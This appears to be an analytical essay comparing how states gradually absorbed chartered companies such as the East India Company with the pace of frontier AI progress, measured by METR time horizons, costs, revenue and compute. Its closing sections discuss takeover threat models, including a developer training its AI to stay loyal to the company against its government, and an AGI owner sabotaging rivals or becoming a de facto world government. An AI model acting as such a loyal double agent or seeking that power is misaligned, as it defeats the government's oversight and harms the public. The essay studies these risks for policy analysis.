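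One late company, the British South Africa Company, lasted longer. Chartered in 1889, it governed what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. Its men invaded the neighboring Transvaal republic at the end of 1895 in the Jameson Raid. The British government responded by taking control of the company's armed forces, but left the company in charge of administration for another quarter of a century.

The table lists the companies by date of charter. The first intervention is the home state's first serious measure after the company had begun to govern territory.

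| Company | Charter | First state intervention | End of company rule | Years between | What prompted the end | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India | 1600 | Payments to the Treasury and dividend cap, 1767 | 1858 | 91 | Rebellion in India | Dividend until 1874, then a buyout at twice the face value of the stock |
| Dutch East India (VOC) | 1602 | Holland's supervising commission, 1782 | 1796 | 14 | Insolvency, French invasion and revolution | The state took over the debts |
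| Virginia | 1606 | Royal inquiry, 1623 | 1624 | 1 | Attack on the colony, debt and feuds | None |
| Hudson's Bay | 1670 | Parliamentary inquiry, 1857 | 1870 | 13 | Canadian federation and fear of US expansion | £300,000 and a share of the land |
| German New Guinea | 1885 | Imperial officials run the administration, 1889 | 1899 | 10 | Continuing losses | 4 million marks and land |
| Royal Niger | 1886 | Inquiry after an attack on the company's port, 1895 | 1900 | 5 | Rivalry with France | £865,000 |
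| Imperial British East Africa | 1888 | Government takes over Uganda, 1893 | 1895 | 2 | Lack of money | £250,000, mostly from Zanzibar |
| British South Africa | 1889 | Control of the armed forces, 1896 | 1923–24 | 27–28 | Settlers' vote for self-government | £3.75 million |

The English East India Company, the usual model for gradual absorption, took more than three times as long to absorb as any other company in this group.

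### Time to act and time between steps

A figure such as 91 years includes both the time governments took to act and the time between steps, when usually no measure was in progress. A government can act quickly and still take generations to finish if it stops after each step.

States took a similar time to act in nearly all the cases, from about one year to three, across almost three centuries and several forms of government. Holland set up its first commission 18 months after war broke out. The joint commission followed two years after the company's appeal of 1788, and the directors left office 14 months after the French invasion. The king of England ended the Virginia Company's charter 26 months after the attack on the colony. The Royal Niger Company lost its territory 18 months after Britain and France agreed on a frontier, and the Hudson's Bay Company lost its territory three years after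 the Canadian federation was formed. Parliament's three crisis measures on India took between 11 and 22 months.

The time from first intervention to takeover ranged from one year to 91 years. Almost all of this variation comes from the time between steps.

The range of one to three years applies only to governments that had already concluded they could not leave things alone. Historians choose the triggering event already knowing what the state did, and warnings that led to nothing are left out. According to Thomassen, the VOC's annual accounts had stopped showing a surplus by the second quarter of the 18th century, but the provinces did not intervene until a war forced them to. Measured from the first visible sign of trouble, the Dutch response took about half a century. In New Guinea, where the losses were continuous, there was no single event to count from.

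### What caused the delays

Historians and contemporaries offer several reasons why states waited. A cause specific to Britain could explain the British delay, but a general cause should also explain why states waited longer in some cases than in others.

Money best explains the pace of absorption. While a company paid the state, ministers had a reason to leave it alone. Parliament let the English company govern Bengal as it liked while the company was supposed to be paying the Treasury, and intervened when the company needed a loan. The States General strictly enforced the VOC's monopoly in return for money or naval support in wartime. Once the VOC depended on public guarantees, state control followed within two years. The companies in East Africa and New Guinea never had surplus revenue to offer, and their governments soon had to choose between paying for them and replacing them.

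The Royal Niger Company is an exception to this explanation. It earned good profits but still lost its territory after 13 and a half years, because Britain feared a clash with France. The Hudson's Bay Company is the opposite exception, since it contributed little to the British Treasury and governed for two centuries. Until Canada and the United States grew toward its lands, no government had much reason to pay to rule them itself. A company could therefore last as long as one that paid the state if it cost the government nothing and caused no trouble.

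Fear about who would receive the new powers also caused long delays in both countries. In Britain it helped to defeat Fox's bill and left the directors in control of most appointments until 1853. A similar fear drove the Dutch quarrel over the Fifth Department, in which the Patriots and the stadtholder's party each tried to stop the other from controlling the new directors. Zeeland's resistance to Holland added a regional dispute of the same kind. The disagreement ended only after a revolution had removed one of the parties. In Virginia, by contrast, the king could act without settling any such quarrel in Parliament.

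The delay from this cause could be very long because each party took up the objection when it went into opposition. In 1853 Parliament got around the objection with competitive examinations, which took control of appointments from the directors without giving it to ministers. This may well have made the transfer of 1858 easier, although the rebellion would probably have forced it anyway.

The evidence on legislators who held company stock is weaker. Many members of Parliament owned East India stock in 1783, yet the Commons passed Fox's bill by a large majority. Many members of the Virginia Company also sat in Parliament, but when the company petitioned the Commons in 1624, the king told MPs to leave the matter to him. In the Netherlands the interests were stronger and more local. Six cities each had a chamber with its own shipyard, warehouses and jobs, and their mayors helped choose the directors.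 Zeeland's politicians were defending an employer and a share of the trade as well as an investment. They delayed reform by about four years but could not prevent it.

British charters were renewed about every 20 years because they had fixed terms, but those terms did not protect companies from state intervention in an emergency. Parliament passed the acts of 1773 and 1784 in the middle of charter terms, and the Batavian Republic removed the VOC's directors before extending the company's charter. The Virginia and Hudson's Bay charters had no end date, yet the first lasted 18 years and the second 200. Expiry dates did sometimes lead legislators to examine a company they would otherwise have ignored. Parliament held its 1857 inquiry into the Hudson's Bay Company because one of the company's trading licenses was about to run out.

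Respect for chartered property affected the terms of a takeover more than its date. Opponents of Fox's bill protested that it would violate the East India Company's charter, but many of them accepted Pitt's milder act a few months later. Where a government was willing to pay, opponents usually ended up negotiating the price. The payments could prolong the last step of the takeover, as they did in Britain. The Virginia Company's shareholders lost everything because the king had found a court that would cancel the charter, and a government with that option did not need to bargain.

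Slow news does not explain the gradual pace, though it is a popular explanation. The long voyage from India could delay a government's response by a season, but it could not account for the decades between steps toward state control. People in Amsterdam could see the Dutch company's crisis as soon as the auctions stopped, yet Holland took 18 months to appoint a commission. By the 1890s telegraph cables connected London with the coasts of Africa, but the British government acted no faster there than Lord North had in 1773. Distance did make it hard to enforce orders in Asia after the state had taken over.

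Weak administration is the most plausible practical cause. Until 1784 the British government had no office that could handle the East India Company's correspondence. The Dutch joint commission was even less well equipped. Thomassen reports that at its first meeting, in August 1790, the commission decided to recruit its clerk from the Dutch company's staff. The man it chose kept his position at the company and his access to its archives, and a former company lawyer became the commission's legal adviser. The members from Holland, who took almost all the initiatives, held most of their meetings without their colleagues from Zeeland.

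A state without officials could therefore supervise a company by using the company's own staff, and the Dutch state later took over the whole business in the same way. This weakens the argument that governments had to wait until they had built their own administration. They could take legal control early if they accepted that the same staff would go on doing the work. They would then depend on employees whose habits and loyalties came from the company, as the slow pace of reform in Batavia after 1796 suggests.

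### War costs and stronger states

Phillips and Sharman offer the most general account of why company-states disappeared. A company-state had to pay for its own protection and still make a profit. For about 150 years the English and Dutch companies managed this in Asia, because European wars seldom reached them in full force and large Asian empires kept order around them. From the middle of the 18th century, the European powers fought each other worldwide, while the Mughal Empire in India and other local empires broke down. The companies conquered territory and taxed its inhabitants to pay for bigger armies, but their costs grew faster than their revenue.

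European states were becoming stronger in the same period. They learned to send armies overseas and to govern at a distance through salaried officials, many of whom they chose by examination. Their navies suppressed piracy, so merchants no longer needed a company with its own warships. Over the 19th century governments stopped needing companies to rule overseas on their behalf. Phillips and Sharman use the failures of the 1880s and 1890s as further evidence. Governments copied the old charters, sometimes word for word, but the new companies either collapsed or kept operating at a loss.

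This explains the general direction well. It also explains the first step in the two largest cases, because war costs and debt led both East India companies to seek help from their governments. According to a review in Connections, a later book by the same authors argues that many Atlantic and African companies were shorter-lived because they faced more competition from private traders and were more likely to be drawn into their home states' wars. The Dutch West India Company fits this description. It spent more than its profits on fighting Portugal for Brazil, had to start again with new capital in 1674, and passed its territories to the state when it closed in 1792.

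The account explains much less well when each company ended. The two East India companies suffered from the same worldwide wars, but the English company outlived the VOC by 62 years. Their different sources of income probably mattered more than the general pressure of war. The VOC depended on auctions in the Netherlands, which a British blockade could stop within months, while the English company increasingly depended on Indian land taxes, which continued in wartime. Phillips and Sharman treat the turn to taxation as part of the companies' decline. In the English case it may also have postponed the end, because it let Britain control an empire without paying for it out of the budget.

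The growing strength of states does not explain the timing of the Dutch takeover either. By the time the Republic removed the directors, it had lost a war, fallen to an invader and changed its constitution. The state was weak, the company was insolvent, and the new regime distrusted the old managers. James I took over Virginia in 1624, more than a century before European states acquired the administrative capacity that Phillips and Sharman describe. And Britain at the height of its power left the British South Africa Company in place for 27 years after the Jameson Raid.

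A review published by the Independent Institute adds "certain powerful intellectual trends" to the causes of decline. Support for free trade was probably one of them. It helps explain why Parliament ended the English company's trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, but not why the company went on governing India for another 25 years.

Phillips and Sharman set out to explain why a type of organization died out, and their explanation need not predict when any particular company fell. The timing depended on more immediate events. A company lost its independence when it could no longer cover its costs, when it was caught in a conflict between powers, or when a revolt showed that it could not govern. A solvent company far from any rival could last a very long time. A company that had already handed the important decisions to ministers could last even longer, because the state had little left to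 gain by abolishing it.

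## How fast frontier AI changes beside the historical timetable

"AI timescale" can refer to how fast models improve, how fast society adopts them, or how fast a developer gains power that matters to a state. These speeds can differ. For example, a hospital may still be deciding whether to use last year's model when a better one comes out, and a developer may double its sales without any government coming to depend on it.

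### How METR measures improvement

The best-known measure of improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task. Models fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, so METR can fit a curve for each model:

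P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The model also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, and a program can score nearly all of them. The people who set the times had never seen the project before, so an employee who knew the code would often be faster.

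### The latest values

In early 2025 the leading models had a 50 percent horizon of around 50 minutes, and METR put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Progress then became faster than that trend. In January 2026 the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Cotra's central guess for the end of the year was 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

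In January, METR (2026) published a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks gave 165.3 days since 2023, so the estimate depends a good deal on which tasks are included. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the decimals mean little.

The horizons of the newest models are less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and judged that the choice of tasks alone could make a horizon estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

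METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used this harder set and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially while others lagged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way.

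In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tested how much the results depend on METR's human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possibility remains untested.

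### From tests to real work

A steady trend on METR's tasks could still be a poor guide to work inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal use. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons double every 130.8 days, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 22 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which would mean the lag is growing. Naam had to infer the METR figures from the models' scores on other tests, but even a large error in them would leave a wide gap.

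The research group Epoch AI reached a similar result by giving models its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Prices, releases and AI's share of AI research

The price of a given ability is falling faster than task length is growing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test falls 13-fold a year, about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the same rate as a fall of 47 percent a quarter since 2023, measured on five tests of mathematics, science and games. At that rate, the cost halves about every 3.2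 months.

Roodman and Bye illustrate this with a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another model did it for four hundredths of a cent. The price fell 750-fold, far more than the roughly 47-fold drop that the average rate of 13-fold a year would produce over 18 months.

Developers also release models at short intervals. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by mid-November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Release dates are a weak measure of progress, because a company can split one advance into several products or hold a model back. But they matter to outside examiners such as METR, which needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and often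 skips one.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This figure has the largest implications because it concerns AI's part in building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the estimate and also proposes measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate on the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

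Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. The share cannot keep growing at that pace, since 26 percent can double only once without exceeding 100. It also does not measure how much faster research goes. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study of November 2026, which found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. If that speedup persisted and grew, future doubling times would be shorter than those measured so far.

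### Adoption, revenue and power over a state

Sales roughly indicate how fast customers are adopting the models. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, cites figures from an August 2026 Financial Times report. Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Anthropic had told investors that 6,000 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion.

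Revenue rises when existing customers use more, as well as when new ones arrive. According to the same report, Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. Revenue also leaves out people who use AI for free. Two months of growth is too little to establish a trend.

The kind of power that matters to a state is harder to measure in an AI developer than in the East India Company, which had soldiers and tax revenue that could be counted. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer may be computing power, because it determines how many copies of a model the developer can run and how large a successor it can train. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch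 AI also estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year.

The table converts these rates into doubling times.

| What is changing | Reported rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Task length since 2019 | 196.5 days per doubling | 6.5 months |
| Task length since 2023 | 130.8 days per doubling | 4.3 months |
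| Cost of reaching a given test score | Falls 13-fold a year | 3.2 months to halve |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, May to July 2026 | $47 billion to $65 billion | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | Fourfold a year | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | Threefold a year | 7.6 months |

How much a government relies on a developer depends on which tasks officials have handed to the developer's models and how long they would need to move those tasks to another supplier. None of these figures measures that reliance. A ministry that uses a model to draft letters could switch in days, but an army that had built its planning around one company's model might need much longer, even if a rival's model were just as good.

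Competition currently limits this kind of dependence. Cotra found that the leading developers had stayed within a few months of one another, so a government refused by one could turn to another and lose little. A three-month lead is about 0.7 of a doubling, enough for a time horizon 1.6 times as long. Falling prices also limit dependence, because an ability that only one company can sell today may be cheap and widely available a year later.

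### What the forecasts predict

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. On November 25 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, and provisionally estimated it at 65 percent, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

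The two forecasts are compatible because the later date is for a more demanding definition. Both come from people who have access to unreleased models and a stake in the company that makes them. They cover what models will be able to do, not how soon anyone will put that ability to use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect that second stage to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption as separate processes. To adopt a tool, companies have to find out where it is reliable, retrain people and reorganize their work around it. In fields such as medicine, they also have to satisfy regulators and courts. The essay's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners rebuilt them around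 electric power, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

The essay also warns against judging adoption by the number of users. It cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5 percent of working hours. It is skeptical of test scores as well, because tests favor what examiners can easily measure, and passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job.

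More recently, in November 2026, Newsroom America reported that Kapoor welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work. Naam and Hong's results also support Kapoor's side of the argument. Revenue growth is harder to reconcile with it, though spending can rise quickly in a few industries while most of the economy changes slowly.

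The slow-diffusion argument is weakest inside the AI companies. A developer that uses its own model needs no sales contract or outside approval, and its staff know the product better than anyone. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, AI took on a substantial part of the company's research within six months. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals, courts and factories will adopt AI slowly, and a developer's position could still change much sooner. A state would then face a powerful company while the wider economy had barely reorganized.

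### Historical intervals in doublings

To compare the chartered companies with frontier AI, the table divides the historical intervals by a doubling time. It uses seven months as the slow doubling time, four months as the fast one, and METR's 130.8 days as the latest estimate.

| Interval | Length | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 130.8 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, introduction to royal assent, 1773 | 34 days | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
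| Cash shortage to Regulating Act, 1772–73 | 11 months | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Rebellion to Government of India Act, 1857–58 | 15 months | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Refusal to recall Hastings to Pitt's act, 1782–84 | 22 months | 3.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Regulating Act to Pitt's act, 1773–84 | 11 years | 19 | 33 | 31 |
| Holland's first commission to removal of the VOC's directors, 1782–96 | 14 years | 24 | 42 | 39 |
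| One full charter term | 20 years | 34 | 60 | 56 |

A time horizon would grow by about 20 percent in the 34 days Parliament spent on the Regulating Act, and about 11-fold in the 15 months between the rebellion and the act of 1858. Over those 15 months, the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 would grow to 135 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work. By the time a government moving at the pace of 1858 had finished responding, the technology would therefore be noticeably different from the one that had alarmed it, but still recognizable.

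If today's trend continued for the 11 years between the two acts, task length would double 31 times, a roughly two-billion-fold increase that would turn 12 hours into millions of years of work. No such task exists, and METR could not test a model on one. The trend will therefore have ended or changed its meaning before the 11 years are up, so a government cannot use the conversion to predict what AI would be like at the end of them.

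Even over short intervals, doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete does not double its power, because difficulty does not rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Success half the time may also be enough for a programmer who can test the result and try again, but it is of little use to an official who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

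A developer's power also depends on what others have. If every leading developer's models improve at the same rate, none gains on its rivals, and a government that buys from them becomes more capable too. A developer also needs chips, electricity and customers who will let its models act, which a longer time horizon does not provide.

A doubling can also bring far more than twice the power. A model that almost breaks into a well-defended computer network gives its owner nothing, while a slightly better one that succeeds could give access to everything on it.

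## Whether slow absorption could keep pace with AI

The argument against a slow takeover of AI developers is about timing, and it has four premises:

1. Within years, AI developers may have capabilities that bear on a state's security and authority.
2. Absorption on the pattern of the chartered companies takes decades.
3. Governments cannot compress that process enough to finish it before the capabilities arrive.
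4. State control that arrives after the capability arrives too late.

If all four claims are true, states will absorb the AI developers faster than they absorbed the chartered companies, or not at all. None of the claims is reliable as stated, though some need only small corrections.

### What a developer could do to a state

On a loose reading, the first premise was already true by mid-2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese computer networks. A product like that affects national security even if its maker obeys every law. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that a developer could become able to resist its own government.

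Whether that could happen within years is uncertain. Segal, who directs technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the frontier developers expect models to keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years. Segal adds that this is not certain and that other researchers are more skeptical.

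Even a very capable model does not give its owner coercive power. A developer has no army or territory. Its models run in data centers that the police can enter and that stop working when someone cuts off the electricity. The developer also needs the government's help with chips, building permits and access to foreign markets.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of very advanced AI, considers a company with a monopoly on frontier AI. Such a company would have nearly all the world's mental labor, adjusted for quality. Forethought estimates that to produce more than half of the world's output, the company would also need more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined, or more than about $400 trillion worth. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before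 a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. Forethought later added that faster doubling looks more plausible if AI first improves its own software far beyond AGI. Overall, it judges that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

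Outgrowing the world is much harder than resisting one government. A company might resist a government without factories or soldiers if the government could no longer do without its products. Cotra describes a case where the police and the armed forces would have to rely on the leading company because only its AI is good enough to defend against AI. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise warns that an AI provider that became too big to fail could erode the government's power to protect national security.

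The East India Company also owed its early freedom more to the British state's dependence on it than to force. According to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, customs duties on the Company's imports at one time supplied a tenth of the British exchequer's revenue, and the state largely left the Company alone while it was profitable. An AI developer could similarly become indispensable to a state well before becoming a military threat.

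### How far a government could compress the process

The second premise, that absorption takes decades, is not true in general. Of eight chartered companies that governed territory, including both East India companies, six lost power within 14 years of the state's first serious intervention. Individual steps could be very quick. Parliament passed the Regulating Act in 34 days, and the Dutch committee that replaced the VOC's directors started work just over two months after the States General approved the change.

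Even in Britain, pauses took up most of the time. Pitt's India Act came 145 months after the Company's cash shortage in July 1772, but Parliament spent only 33 of those months responding to the two crises. It paused for about nine years in between.

For AI, 33 months is still a long time. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in about that time. At the seven-month doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, time horizons would grow about 26-fold. The third premise therefore depends on whether a modern government could move faster than Lord North and Pitt did.

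Crises may come more often with AI than they did with the chartered companies. The British pauses usually lasted until something else went wrong, so a serious AI incident every year would leave no room for a pause of nine years. The Cairo Review predicts that American control will grow through improvised responses to disputes over hacking, biology or self-improving AI rather than through legislation. Officials would then have little time to find the faults in one measure before adding the next, though learning from mistakes is one of the main advantages of going step by step.

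AI developers also have no charters that must expire before the state can act, but this is a limited advantage because Parliament never waited for a renewal in a crisis. Without renewal dates, governments may even act more slowly, since nothing forces them to review the developers in quiet times.

AI may speed up administration too. The Board of Control began with a staff of eleven, while a modern regulator could have AI models read all of a developer's records and draft rules overnight. But those models would probably come from the developers it supervised. The Dutch commission that recruited its clerk from the VOC's staff had a similar problem.

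Orders under existing law can already take effect within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that a government letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for every customer to comply. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown just after midnight. But this was a power to forbid, and the government already had it under export controls. For new powers, a government must usually go to the legislature, and then perhaps defend the new law in court.

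### A century of progress in ten years

Better technology does not shorten the calendars of legislatures, elections and courts. To illustrate why this could matter, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine every discovery and political event of the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic test would then come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

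If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same history would happen sooner. But people and their institutions are hard to speed up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse add a second version. In it, technology advances at its normal rate from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. With less time to understand each development, people would make worse decisions. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

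With the tenfold speedup, even the quick steps of the British takeover would look slow. About nine years of technical change would happen in the 11 months between the Company's cash shortage and the Regulating Act, and more than 27 years of change in the 33 months that Britain spent on its first two crises. An American president's four-year term would see 40 years of change, so any law that described the technology in detail would be out of date before the next election.

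MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring about a century of progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that models get about ten times more efficient at using it each year. Together these rates would multiply the research AI can do by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research would grow far faster than it ever has. The estimate assumes that both trends last until then, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that need expensive experiments.

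They also conclude that AI advisers might help a great deal, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast governments could decide. This supports the third premise where governments need new laws, but much less where the executive can act under existing laws, as the American government did in June 2026. How much a government can speed up absorption thus depends largely on which powers it already has when the pace picks up.

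### How Britain absorbed an army

The fourth premise, that control after the capability comes too late, conflicts with what happened to the East India Company. *The constitution and powers of the Government of India* puts the Company's forces in 1772 at 52,500 men, plus more than 1,400 officers. Ilbert gives 30,000 for about the same time, but on either figure the Company was a military power before ministers had any say in how it governed. By 1857 its army had about 280,000 men, 45,000 of them Europeans, and the Crown took over that army as well.

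Britain brought the Company under control without having more soldiers in India. No royal troops were there from 1763 to 1779, so when Parliament passed the Regulating Act, the only British-led army in India belonged to the Company. Parliament could still make the Company obey by controlling only the people who gave the orders. The Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where ministers and courts could reach them, and it needed a public loan. Its officers were British, and its army was five months away by sea.

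Many of the Company's European soldiers did resist the final transfer to the Crown's service. They demanded either a new enlistment bonus or a discharge, and about 10,000 took the discharge and a free passage home. They objected to their terms of service and had no wish to keep the Company in power.

An American AI developer is in some ways easier to reach than that army was, because its directors and many of its data centers are in the United States. But controlling the directors may not give the government control of the company's AI. Cotra warns that a developer might train its AI to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, and that a government relying on such an AI would in effect have double agents throughout its offices. Unlike soldiers, who could decide for themselves whom to obey, such an AI could keep following its training after the government had replaced the directors,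 at least until someone retrained it.

A developer's capabilities are also harder to see than an army. Thousands of soldiers need pay and barracks, so officials can roughly count them. Segal points out that developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. The Company's soldiers could not have marched on London, but a model that can break into computer networks could attack government systems from anywhere.

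The premise also does not specify for whom control would come too late. Pitt's act gave Parliament the power it wanted, but came too late to help the victims of the Bengal famine of 1770. Similarly, a government might remain more powerful than an AI developer throughout and still act only after a model had helped someone release a pathogen. If premise four is about preventing such harm, Britain's success in absorbing the Company does nothing to refute it.

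### An army that doubles every seven months

The Company's army grew fast for its time. Hodder Education's *Clive and Hastings in India*, an article for students, gives 3,000 soldiers in 1750 and 260,000 in 1803, so the army doubled about every eight years. A second thought experiment starts with 52,500 men in July 1772 and keeps Parliament's dates, but uses the seven-month doubling time for AI instead.

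| Date | Event | Army if it doubled every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| July 1772 | Directors admit the cash shortage | 52,500 |
| June 1773 | Regulating Act | 156,000 |
| December 1773 | None | About 280,000, its real size in 1857 |
| Late 1780 | None | More than everyone alive at the time |
| August 1784 | Pitt's India Act | About 90 billion |

The army would have tripled while the government was responding to the first crisis. By early February 1773, more than three months before North introduced his bill, it would have passed 100,000 men, about the size the standing British Army reached thirty years later. That growth is alarming but perhaps still manageable, since the Company would have been even shorter of money than it really was. Any hope of control would have been lost in the eleven years between the two acts. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that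 AI time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, the army would have grown about eightfold before the Regulating Act, although the post also predicts that growth will slow down again.

The last two rows are impossible, and the Company would have run out of money long before it ran out of recruits. It was already £1.3 million short with an army of 52,500. Each doubling of the army would have roughly doubled the bill, and the Company would soon have had to ask Lord North for more help on whatever terms he chose. AI developers also need vast amounts of outside money, which gives governments and investors some hold over them. But the price of a given AI ability falls about 13-fold a year, and the Company's cost per soldier never fell that fast.

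The experiment also holds the Crown's forces fixed. If the royal army had doubled every seven months too, it would have kept pace with the Company. A government that can buy the best models from several developers is in roughly the same position. The danger comes when one developer's abilities grow much faster than those of its rivals and the state.

### Why a government would probably stop a company

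Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that it describes as work in progress, assumes that the first organization to build AGI chooses whom the AGI will obey. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, its owner might raise an army very quickly, sabotage rival projects or disarm other powers without bloodshed. The owner could become the world's government in practice "unless quickly checked by other actors." But Forethought thinks that a company would have trouble escaping its own government even if AI advanced very fast.

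The owner could be a company, a single government or a group of governments. Forethought considers a company the least likely to get that far. Its home government starts with much greater armed force and can monitor the company. Once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government can seize it or threaten to.

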